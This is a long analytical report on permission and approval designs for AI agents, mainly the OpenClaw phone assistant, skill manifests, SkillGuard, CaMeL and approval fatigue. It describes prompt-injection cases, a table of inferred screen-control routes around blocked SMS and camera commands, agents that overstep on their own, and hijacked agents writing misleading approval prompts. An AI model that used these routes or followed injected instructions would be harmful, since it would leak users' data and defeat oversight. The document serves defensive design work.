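A new browser plugin would require another assessment, because it could bring in hostile web pages and send data out through links. *Recursive Governance* (Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes automating such reviews for financial companies. The proposed system keeps its inventory of agents as a dependency graph and updates it whenever someone changes an agent's configuration or a supplier changes the underlying model. If one agent fails validation, the system also blocks every agent that depends on it. In a simulation with 17 agents,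 one failure blocked six others, and the other ten kept running.

A change of model can be easy to miss. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of judgements, but the service used Opus 4.8 for 50 of them. In 36 of those cases, the only sign was a log field that recorded which model had answered. Anyone whose assessment relies on one model's injection rate should therefore check that field too.

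### Are the probabilities just guesses?

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models as Bayesian networks and used simulation to combine estimates across their ranges. For one of the models, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. Murray and colleagues still advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

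They published the numbers anyway, because specific estimates let experts find exactly where they disagree. In the assistant example, one analyst might expect one hostile message a month and another a hundred. The analysts would disagree about the total risk but could still agree that the camera raises it. They would also know that counting hostile messages would do more to settle the argument than refining the impact scores.

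Analysts who refuse to estimate the dependence between risks, then multiply the separate risks, are still guessing, because multiplying assumes that the dependence is zero. Yang's measurements contradict that assumption for two language-model judges.

If the estimated risk ranges from acceptable to intolerable, a developer can't use the calculation to decide whether to release the assistant. The developer can instead forbid the combination, for instance by never letting one session use both the camera and messaging. This requires the first three steps of the procedure but no probabilities.

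Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all use firm guarantees against unacceptable events and probabilities for the rest. For agents, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) states that formal limits on actions give strong guarantees regardless of the model's reasoning, but make the agent less flexible. For example, a user whose assistant can't combine the camera with messaging will have to photograph a damaged parcel and send the picture to the shop herself.

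That is often a good trade when the harm is severe, especially if the user rarely needs the combination. But the ban is only as reliable as the software that enforces it. In the case MITRE examined, an attacker who could switch off confirmations in OpenClaw's configuration could presumably also have removed a ban stored there.

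## Which permission designs limit dangerous combinations?

In OpenClaw, the job of enforcing a ban on using the camera and messaging together falls mostly to the gateway, the central program that connects the model to its plugins and devices. Digital Trends' *OpenClaw lands on Android and iOS* (2026) reports that the phone apps released in June connect to a gateway on the user's own computer rather than running the AI themselves. OpenClaw calls each paired phone or computer a node, and the agent operates it through named commands, such as one that gets the location and another that takes a photo.

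OpenClaw's *Node command policy*, in its September 2026 edition, lists what must be true before a command can run:

1. The device declared the command when it connected to the gateway.
2. The person who runs the gateway has approved the command for that device.
3. The gateway's allowlist for that type of device includes the command.
4. The device's operating system grants any permission the command needs.

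Ordinary pairing does not approve any commands. If an updated phone app later declares new commands, the old ones keep working, but the new ones need approval first. In June, OpenClaw documented only two gates, the device's declaration and a check at the gateway.

The allowlist differs by platform. On Android, it includes 19 commands by default, while a shorter list of sensitive commands needs a separate opt-in at the gateway.

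| Allowed by default on Android | Needs a separate opt-in |
|---|---|
| Read the location, contacts, calendar, call log and latest photos | Take photos or video |
| List notifications and act on them | Send or search text messages |
| Read the screen and operate it | Record the screen |
| List the phone's cameras | Add contacts, calendar events or reminders |

OpenClaw calls the default list a ceiling because the phone must also offer the command. Screen control works only while the user has Accessibility Control switched on in the app. According to OpenClaw's *Node device commands*, location is off by default and the camera works only while the OpenClaw app is in the foreground. Sending a text requires both Android's SMS permission and the gateway opt-in, and granting one does not grant the other. This is a strength of the design, because a careless tap on the phone is not enough to let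 the agent send texts.

### A rule for one command

The gateway checks each command by its exact name, without considering which other commands are available. If a user has allowed both location and SMS, the policy has no rule against reading the location and sending it by SMS.

The policy may also fail to restrict SMS as promised. An agent could presumably use screen control to get around the blocked command, just as it can get around a refused SMS permission. The command for operating the screen is on the default list, and the policy doesn't forbid its use in any specific app. Other blocked commands seem to have similar substitutes.

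| Blocked command | Likely route through the screen |
|---|---|
| Send a text | Open the messaging app, type the text and tap "send" |
| Search texts | Open the messaging app and read the conversations |
| Take a photo | Open the camera app, tap the shutter and fetch the latest photo |
| Add a calendar event | Fill in the form in the calendar app |

These routes are inferences from OpenClaw's list of commands, not documented features or demonstrated attacks. The photo route combines a command to operate the screen with one to fetch recent photos. OpenClaw allows both by default, but the phone must also offer them. This route might avoid the rule that OpenClaw must be in the foreground, because a different app would take the picture.

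Adding the SMS command to the gateway's deny list would not be enough to prevent texting. The list overrides every other setting, but only for the exact commands on it. The user would also have to deny the screen command or leave Accessibility Control off.

Even then, the agent may have other ways to send messages. OpenClaw's *Android app* explains that the phone never forwards notifications from WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord or Signal, because the gateway can have its own connections to those services. OpenClaw excludes them to keep replies in the right conversation, not for privacy. An agent that can read the phone's location and send WhatsApp messages through the gateway can disclose where the user is without the phone's SMS permission.

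### Which apps can the agent control?

On computers, OpenClaw sorts some screen actions by risk. For example, OpenClaw's *Computer use* puts browser downloads and forced closing of apps in separate high-risk groups. This classification doesn't add a prompt before each action. The agent still needs an approved pairing, an enabled tool and the operating system's permissions, but these remain in effect once granted.

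OpenClaw has also loosened one default. In July, it called the desktop-control command "dangerous" and kept the Mac setting for it off by default. In the later documentation, the setting is on by default but stays off if it was turned off earlier.

One component OpenClaw uses to operate the screen can limit an agent to particular apps and windows. OpenClaw runs it without those limits because they must be declared before the session starts, while the agent discovers apps and windows as it works. To use the limits, someone would have to predict what each task needs or approve broad groups of apps in advance.

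Anthropic makes the opposite choice for Claude's computer use. Claude can control only the apps that the user has approved in the current session, and the software warns the user about apps that give access to the command line, files or system settings. Anthropic also blocks some apps by default. Refusing to approve the messaging app would stop Claude from sending a text through the screen, but a user who approves both a map and a messaging app in one session allows the same combination again. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid risky operations, but acknowledges that Claude may occasionally carry them out anyway.

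### What a skill declares and what it can do

OpenClaw requires paired devices to declare their commands, but the common SKILL.md format has no such requirement for skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares what a skill declares, what the user understands when approving it, and what the agent's software enforces.

Suppose a skill offers to convert videos into GIFs. The user reads the description, perhaps glances at the instructions, and approves access to a few video files. But the instructions can direct the agent to do anything it can do, which may include running programs and sending data out. Researchers at Cato demonstrated this with a GIF converter that downloaded and ran ransomware while returning harmless output to the agent.

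The approval may also last longer than the user expects. It carries over to later sessions without another prompt, and it is tied to the skill's name rather than the version she read. If the author, or someone who has taken over the author's account, later changes the instructions, the new version is already approved.

An optional field lets a skill's author list the tools it uses, but the standard doesn't require software to enforce the list. Li and colleagues, who treat the list as a restriction, found that Claude Code applies it when authorising tools, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, ignores it.

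According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026), however, the field pre-approves the listed tools, so the agent stops asking before it uses them, and in at least one major agent every other tool remains callable. On this reading, the field removes an approval step and restricts nothing, even where the software honours it. A user who takes it for a limit overestimates their protection, which is more dangerous than underestimating it.

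Few skills use the field for declaring tools. Among 6,061 marketplace listings that Pandey and colleagues could read, 770 (12.7%) declared any. Of those, 59% understated what their files could do, with a rate of 88% on ClawHub and 31% on the other marketplace, skillsmp. These percentages depend on a language model's reading of each skill, and the sample deliberately excludes the most popular and the least used skills.

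Android apps had the opposite problem, typically requesting more permissions than they needed. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. An Android app can't use a permission it hasn't requested, so cautious developers request extra permissions, but a skill loses nothing by not declaring an ability.

ChatGPT Plugins, an earlier design that OpenAI offered in 2023 and 2024, avoided this gap because each plugin could perform only the operations in a declared list and went through a review before publication. Li and colleagues attribute the design's low adoption partly to the programming skill needed to write that list and to its inability to express longer procedures.

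### Making each skill keep to its declaration

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) enforces the permissions that a skill declares. Each skill has a manifest that lists its permissions, marks each one as allow, confirm or deny, and can restrict them further, for example to one folder. Before every tool call, SkillGuard translates the call into a permission and looks for a matching entry in the manifest. A shell command can hide many actions, so a small read-only agent first inspects the command and any script it runs. If the inspection fails, SkillGuard blocks the command.

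In one test, an attacker had added a "backup" step to a skill that edits Word documents. The step was designed to upload the document to the attacker. The manifest didn't include posting to the web, so SkillGuard stopped the upload without having to judge whether the instruction sounded suspicious.

The researchers used 50 cases on three agents, with a disguised and an obvious version of each attack.

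| | Without SkillGuard | With SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised attacks that succeeded | 53 of 150 (35.3%) | 31 of 150 (20.7%) |
| Obvious attacks that succeeded | 55 of 150 (36.7%) | 27 of 150 (18.0%) |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 108 of 124 (87.1%) | 100 of 124 (80.6%) |

The whole loss in usefulness came from one agent, Codex CLI, which completed 97.6% of its tasks without SkillGuard and 78.0% with it. SkillGuard also used about 25% more tokens on average. The test automatically approved every permission request that a manifest covered, so an attentive user might have stopped more attacks. But the researchers wrote the manifests themselves after studying the safe version of each skill, and the marketplace figures suggest that ordinary authors would write them less carefully.

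SkillGuard fails when an attack needs only permissions that the skill already has. A manipulated email skill contained an instruction to forward every message in the inbox to another address. Forwarding uses the same permissions as ordinary sending, so SkillGuard did not block it. Pan and colleagues suggest limiting skills to particular internet domains. That would stop a skill from contacting a server outside those domains, but not from forwarding mail to a stranger through the user's normal mail service. To prevent that, the manifest would have to restrict the recipients.

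SkillGuard combines the permissions of all the skills loaded in a session into one list and checks actions against it. A location skill and a messaging skill would therefore together give the session everything needed to disclose a location, though this was not tested. The messaging skill might even be able to use the location skill's permission.

SkillGuard would also need new categories for a phone assistant. Its 21 types of protected resource include the camera and microphone, but not location or messages.

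Pan and colleagues compare SkillGuard with two other systems. Progent checks individual tool calls against a programmable policy, and AgentBound gives each tool server an Android-style manifest. Both can restrict what one component does, but this prevents a dangerous combination only if the policy's author anticipated it.

### Checking the whole installed set

A set-level check tests all installed plugins together for dangerous combinations. Each time the user adds a plugin, the software runs a calculation such as Spera's closure on the whole set and checks the result for forbidden outcomes.

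In OpenClaw, such a check would start with the available commands and add a connection that the command policy leaves out, which is that an agent with screen control and a messaging app can send messages. If the location command is also available, the agent could make the forbidden disclosure by sending the location in a message. The software could then refuse the new plugin, ask the user to remove something, or require approval before messages go out.

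False alarms are the main drawback. At SkillReact's rates, a user with 15 individually safe skills would face about 23 warnings, and perhaps four of them would matter. Someone who sees that many warnings is likely to start dismissing them.

A check of the whole set of skills also misses any connection that nobody has described. Its result is valid only until a skill changes, so the software would have to repeat the check at every update and tie each approval to a particular version.

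An installation check also can't account for the task, so a user who wants location and messaging together for one task but not for another gets the same answer for both. Checking each session separately is more flexible.

### Limiting what may meet in one session

In June 2025, Simon Willison described a "lethal trifecta" for AI agents: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, find private data and send it out. Willison advises against combining all three, because nobody can rely on the model to ignore the instruction.

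Meta adapted the idea in October 2025 in *Agents Rule of Two*. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

Meta says an agent should not work autonomously if its task needs all three and can't be divided between fresh sessions. It needs supervision by a person or another reliable check.

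Meta's rule covers actions as well as data leaks. The invitation that made Gemini open a user's windows sent out no private data, so it falls outside the trifecta. But it involved untrusted input and a change to the world, so Meta's rule would require supervision if the window controls count as a sensitive system.

Meta's diagram originally marked the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change things as safe. Willison objected that this combination can do harm even without access to private data, and Meta later changed the label to "lower risk". Meta's rule is therefore a minimum, because an agent that follows it can still cause damage.

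OpenClaw's default list for Android covers all three properties. Calendar events and notifications bring in text from outsiders, location and contacts are private data, and screen control lets the agent act and communicate. If a user switches on all of these features, the agent should not work unsupervised under Meta's rule. Leaving screen control off might not change this, because the agent can also send messages through the gateway's chat connections.

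Limiting these combinations most restricts the assistants that people want, because reading an email, consulting the calendar and replying requires all three properties. A developer could have one session read the email and a new one write the reply, but the reply usually depends on the email's content. If the developer passes that text along, or if the agent keeps it in a shared memory, the untrusted content enters the new session too.

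Both rules are design guidelines, so they have no attack rate to measure. They are useful because they are simple enough to apply while an agent is still being designed. They also help against some errors that involve no attacker. For example, Muse had access to a buyer's messages, the seller's address and a way to reply, so the Rule of Two would have required supervision of the keyboard sale.

### Tracking where the data goes

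Data-flow control allows the three properties together but restricts how information moves between them. The best-known system is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

CaMeL divides the work between two models. One receives the user's request but no untrusted content, and writes a short program for the task. The other extracts values, such as an address, from untrusted content but can't call tools. Conventional software then runs the program, recording where each value came from and who may receive it. Before every tool call, the software checks those records against a written policy.

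To answer "How far am I from my three o'clock meeting?", the program would look up the event, extract its address, get the phone's location and calculate the distance. It would have no step for sending a message. An instruction hidden in the invitation could not add one, because the model that reads the invitation doesn't write the program. At worst, the attacker could supply a false address and make the answer wrong.

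If the user asks the assistant to send her location to a friend, the program does contain a sending step. The policy might allow a location to go only to people the user has named. The software would then send it to the friend but block it if the recipient's number had come from an outsider's text.

CaMeL completed 77% of tasks in AgentDojo, a set of everyday agent tasks with injection attacks, while the undefended system completed 84%. That is a modest loss for a defence that does not depend on a model recognising attacks. But someone has to write the policies, and strict ones interrupt the user more often. CaMeL also handles tasks such as "check my inbox and handle what's needed" poorly, because the model that plans the work isn't allowed to read the emails that determine what to do.

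The design can also leak information indirectly. For example, if the program sends one outgoing request for each private item, an observer can learn how many items there are without seeing them. If the planning model itself wrongly includes a text to the organiser in its plan, only a policy against that message would stop it. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues at Microsoft presented in 2025, also labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness, and blocks tool calls that would break its rules.

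Screen control is much harder to fit into this scheme because an agent normally looks at the screen before choosing each action. Foerster and colleagues tried to solve this in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). Their planning model writes out every step in advance, with branches for what might appear on the screen. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a set of computer tasks. An attacker could still alter the screen so that the agent followed the wrong branch of a legitimate plan.

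The designs differ most clearly in whether they can distinguish unwanted messages from wanted ones. In the table, the assistant has location and messaging plugins, and their individual permissions allow both.

| Design | Hidden instruction to send the location | User asks to send it to a friend |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's command policy | Allowed | Allowed |
| SkillGuard | Allowed | Allowed |
| Strict set-level check | Blocked, because one plugin can't be installed | Blocked for the same reason |
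| Rule of Two | Needs supervision | Needs supervision |
| CaMeL with a suitable policy | Blocked | Allowed |

Permission limits don't help if an attacker can change the software that checks them. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they examined, including OpenClaw, ran their file-access controls at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text. An attacker who gains control of that code may therefore control the file checks too. Of OpenClaw's safeguards, the phone's own permissions should best withstand such an attack, because Android enforces them on a different device.

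### What Android and Apple offer instead of the screen

Operating systems can give agents a narrower way to use apps. Android 16 introduced AppFunctions, which lets an app offer an agent specific actions, such as creating a note. According to Google's developer documentation, the app's developer defines each action and the information it needs. An agent needs a dedicated permission to use these actions, and Android initially reserved that permission for privileged system apps.

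Apple's App Intents framework lets developers offer actions from their apps to Siri, Shortcuts and other system features. According to Apple's documentation, developers can also require the user to unlock the device or confirm an action before it runs.

Named actions make permission rules useful again, because software can recognise and block a "send message" action in any app, whereas a tap on the screen could do anything. They also help data-flow controls, because the recipient and the text arrive as separate values that the software can label. However, named actions don't stop a model from combining them. An agent that may use one app's location action and another's messaging action can still put the location in a message unless something else prevents it.

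Actions that app developers offer to agents will not replace screen control soon. An agent can use only the actions that developers choose to offer, and an independent agent such as OpenClaw cannot use an interface reserved for system apps. Google has also been developing screen automation for apps that offer no actions.

The narrower interfaces let app developers choose which actions to offer an agent, a choice they lack when the agent reads the screen. A private messaging app could offer an action for sending messages but none for reading conversations. That would protect the user's correspondents only if the agent also had no access to the screen.

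## When should an agent have to ask before it acts?

An approval rule lets an agent keep an ability that refusing a permission would take away, but a person must approve each use. The phone assistant keeps its messaging plugin and can text anyone, but it sends each message only after the user approves it.

Asking first suits abilities that are often useful and only sometimes dangerous, such as sharing a location. The agent must also have the user's consent before it shares the information, so the protection depends on how well she answers each request. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve everything as a formality, the agent's real autonomy is higher than its settings indicate.

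Autonomy in this sense is separate from an agent's capability. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo et al., 2025) sorts agents into five levels of autonomy, based largely on abilities such as memory, planning and reflection. A developer can require an agent at any of those levels to get approval before it acts.

### Four rules for one request

Suppose the user types, "Tell Ana where I am." The assistant has to look up Ana's number, read the phone's location and send a message. A developer could choose among four approval rules:

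- Ask before each action.
- Ask once per task, by showing the user a plan and having the software hold the agent to it.
- Ask only before actions on a list of sensitive ones, which here covers sending messages and using the camera.
- Ask before every action that follows the reading of outside content, meaning text that someone other than the user wrote.

A contact card that an outsider sent to the user might contain a hidden instruction for the assistant to text her location to a stranger as well, or to open a link that sends the location to an attacker's server. A hostile skill might make the assistant copy each message to the skill's publisher. Even without an attack, the model might choose the wrong one of two Anas in the user's contacts.

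| Rule | Prompts for the ordinary request | Text to a stranger | Link carrying the location | Copy to the skill's publisher | Wrong Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | 3 | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Each task | 1 | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Missed |
| Sensitive actions | 1 | Stopped | Missed | Stopped | Stopped |
| After outside content | 0 | Stopped | Stopped | Missed | Missed |

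These results are worked out by hand, not measured. They assume that the user typed Ana's usual card herself, that each prompt shows the exact recipient, and that she reads every prompt and refuses anything she didn't ask for.

Asking the user to approve each task doesn't stop the assistant from choosing the wrong Ana, because the user approves the plan before the assistant looks up the number. The software also has to hold the agent to that plan. Otherwise, an instruction in the contact card takes effect after the user has agreed.

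The sensitive-actions rule covers only the actions on its list, which in this example leaves out opening links. OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent, Codex, includes access to a new website among the actions that trigger a review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests a broader test, in which automated policy can handle low-risk, reversible actions, while a person reviews those that are high-impact, irreversible, external or unfamiliar. Sending someone a location would need review because it is external and irreversible.

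The outside-content rule interrupts the user least, but it requires the software to identify who wrote what. If the software treats every contact card as outside content, the rule stops all four problems, but the ordinary request produces two prompts, so the rule becomes almost the same as asking every time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products and found that 15 asked for approvals during a task, but none let users help by labeling data sources as trusted or untrusted.

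### Approval fatigue

Thirty requests like the one to Ana would produce 90 prompts under the strictest rule. The best evidence on how people respond to that many prompts comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asked users by default before running commands or changing files, and that over time they stopped paying close attention.

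Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are probably harmless, so that rate doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

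Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so having them review the commands it allowed would have reduced the misses only to 110.

The comparison supports a product decision that Anthropic had an interest in defending. The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better. But low stakes don't easily explain why the testers did worse as a session went on, since the stakes were equally low at the start.

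Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had set the agent to approve its own actions. These choices also tend to accumulate. Wang and colleagues found no product with a principled way to narrow permissions after a user has clicked "always allow".

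OpenAI has moved in the same direction as Anthropic. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a protected environment and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user, but a second agent reviewed them instead and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

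Automated review can also fail. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewing agent into approving commands, and they say that automated review does not guarantee security. In tests on artificial examples, the reviewer denied 99.3% of actions caused by certain prompt injections, but only 90.3% of those in which the agent under review had overstepped on its own. The reviewer also checks only actions that leave the protected environment.

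None of these figures comes from an assistant that handles locations and cameras. In an update dated 22 October 2026, Anthropic said it would make auto mode the default in most Claude apps for individual and team subscribers, although its published data covers only Claude Code.

One of Anthropic's figures supports asking once per task. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may be rejecting plans because they dislike the approach rather than because they have spotted a danger, but the higher rate suggests that they read the plans.

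A developer can test whether approvals still work by adding known-bad proposals to the approval prompts, counting how many the user refuses, and blocking any the user approves before they take effect. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommend this kind of test.

### Reading the prompt may not be enough

A careful user can still approve a harmful action if the approval prompt is misleading. A hijacked agent that writes its own approval prompts can make a disclosure sound routine. In the later attack on Gemini, for example, the user said "yes" to a question that the hijacked model had written.

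An accurate description can also leave out what matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note gets the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved that recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the prompt reveals the problem. A phone assistant could leak the user's location in the same way, by writing it into a note and later asking to send Ana "today's notes".

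Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per kind. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
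| The same facts, linked into one statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Linking those facts reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the danger depended on several steps in sequence, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the linked version.

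Even with the best prompt, participants approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, which should have made participants suspicious, whereas a phone user might see hundreds of harmless prompts before a bad one. Reading 30 prompts at 33 seconds each would also take more than 16 minutes.

The linked version uses a separate monitor that records what the agent does and ignores the agent's own account. Whenever the agent writes a file, the monitor treats the file as possibly containing anything the agent read to produce it. Hossain and colleagues report that the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When they used it to block actions, including those it lacked the evidence to judge, the share of runs with a harmful effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent.

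### Predicting what the user would say

Another way to reduce prompts is to learn what each user would answer. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026), Wu, Yang and colleagues recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools for tasks such as travel, banking and home control. They could share always, share once, refuse once or refuse always. In a quarter of the questions, the assistant asked for data it didn't need.

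Participants chose "always share" for 55.6% of entertainment data but only 22.2% of financial data. They were more cautious with sensitive items such as passport details and after seeing the assistant make mistakes. Older participants gave lasting consent less often, and those who used AI more gave it more often.

People were also more willing to share information when they thought the task required it. They agreed to share about 78% of the unneeded items that they wrongly thought were necessary, but about 38% of those they recognised as unnecessary. A hijacked assistant could exploit this by giving a plausible reason for its request.

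Wu and colleagues built a predictor from two parts. The first works like a film recommendation system and finds people who have made choices similar to the user's. The second is a language model that predicts whether the user would allow or refuse a new request, based on the user's past decisions, some personal details such as age range, and the first part's most confident predictions.

| Version of the predictor | Requests it decides | Accuracy |
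|---|---|---|
| No history for this user | 100% | 66.9% |
| History from 1 to 4 earlier tasks | 100% | 77.7% |
| Full history from the study | 100% | 85.1% |
| Full history, confident predictions only | 25.9% | 94.4% |

The test set contained 5,244 permissions and 2,319 refusals, so a program that allowed everything would have been right 69.3% of the time, though it would have protected nobody. Without any history, the predictor was slightly less accurate than that.

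Wrongly allowing a request can do much more harm than wrongly refusing one. The full version wrongly refused 14.8% of the requests that users would have allowed, or about 780, which would lead to a failed task or an extra question. It also wrongly allowed 15.2% of the requests that users would have refused, or about 350, and nobody can take back data once a stranger has it. Acting only on confident predictions reduces the errors but leaves about three-quarters of the decisions to the user.

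Everyday use would probably be harder for the predictor than the test was. Wu and colleagues scored it only on "always" and "never" answers, which made up less than half of the total, and left out the cases in which people wanted to be asked again. Accuracy for the SMS tool was 76.4%, tied for the lowest of any tool.

The request about Ana exposes a more basic gap in the design. The predictor uses the user's request, the type of data and the tool requesting it, but not the message's recipient. If a hijacked assistant texted the location to a stranger, those three inputs could be the same as for a text to Ana. A prediction that the user would share her location by SMS could therefore allow both messages.

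### A theory of least autonomy

Under least privilege, an old security principle, each program gets only the permissions it needs. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that a company must also limit what its agents can reach by influencing one another. He uses "autonomy" to mean this combined reach, whether or not a person approves the actions.

His theory starts with a tree of the company's resources, divided into divisions, departments and teams. The "blast radius" of two actions measures how far apart their resources are:

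d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole company as zero. F ranges from 1 to 2 and rises with sensitivity. In Parisel's example, a sensitive pair has an F of 1.75. If one resource is in Finance and the other is in Engineering, two departments in the same division, D is 1 and the blast radius is 1.75 ÷ 8, or about 0.22. If the resources are in different divisions, D is 0 and the blast radius is 0.875.

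One agent can influence another if it writes something the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly. The theory counts this influence only when the blast radius across their relevant actions reaches a threshold that the company sets. Parisel then defines collusion as any of these situations:

- An agent that can approve another's access can also influence that agent.
- An agent can influence the one that approves its access.
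- An agent can influence another, and together they can reach areas that the company requires to stay separate.

These conditions can hold even if no agent intends anything. The second resembles a hijacked assistant writing its own approval request, except that another agent answers it instead of the user. A system satisfies least autonomy if it has no collusion, the company has authorised every relevant influence, and no agent's combined reach exceeds a set limit.

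Parisel acknowledges that blast radius ignores what an action does. Reading a file and deleting it involve the same resource, so the distance between them is zero. The distance between reading a mailbox and sending from it would also be zero if both belong to one resource, even though an agent that can do both can leak private mail.

The theory also leaves out time and conditional approvals, so it can't distinguish an agent that asks before sending from one that doesn't. It covers confidentiality and integrity but not physical safety, which matters for an agent that opens windows. Its results depend on how someone draws the tree and chooses the thresholds. Parisel illustrates the method with an invented company and presents it as a way to find arrangements that need review. It could help a company decide where to require approvals, but a phone owner would need something much simpler.

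### Countdowns, undo and notice

Some actions don't need approval because the user can easily reverse them. A countdown, a notice or an undo button is less helpful when more harm remains after the user steps in.

| Action | What remains after someone reverses it | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Turning on a light | A little wasted electricity | Notice and an off switch |
| Turning on a boiler | A bill that grows until someone notices | Notice and an automatic shut-off |
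| Opening a window | The results of anyone getting in | Approval |
| Sending a location | The recipient's knowledge of where the user was | Approval |
| Streaming from a camera | Every image already sent | Approval |

These recommendations are judgements based on the actions themselves, not on a trial. If an assistant wrongly turns on a light, a notice ten minutes later is soon enough. If an attacker has already recorded ten minutes of video, switching off the camera prevents further recording but doesn't recover the footage. A notice is still worth sending so that the user can disconnect the assistant and warn anyone else in the video.

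A countdown lets the user stop the first image from being sent, but only if she is looking at the phone. If the action goes ahead when the time runs out, a sleeping user's silence counts as consent. That may be acceptable for a light, but for a camera the agent should cancel the action unless she approves it, which turns the countdown into an approval request with a deadline.
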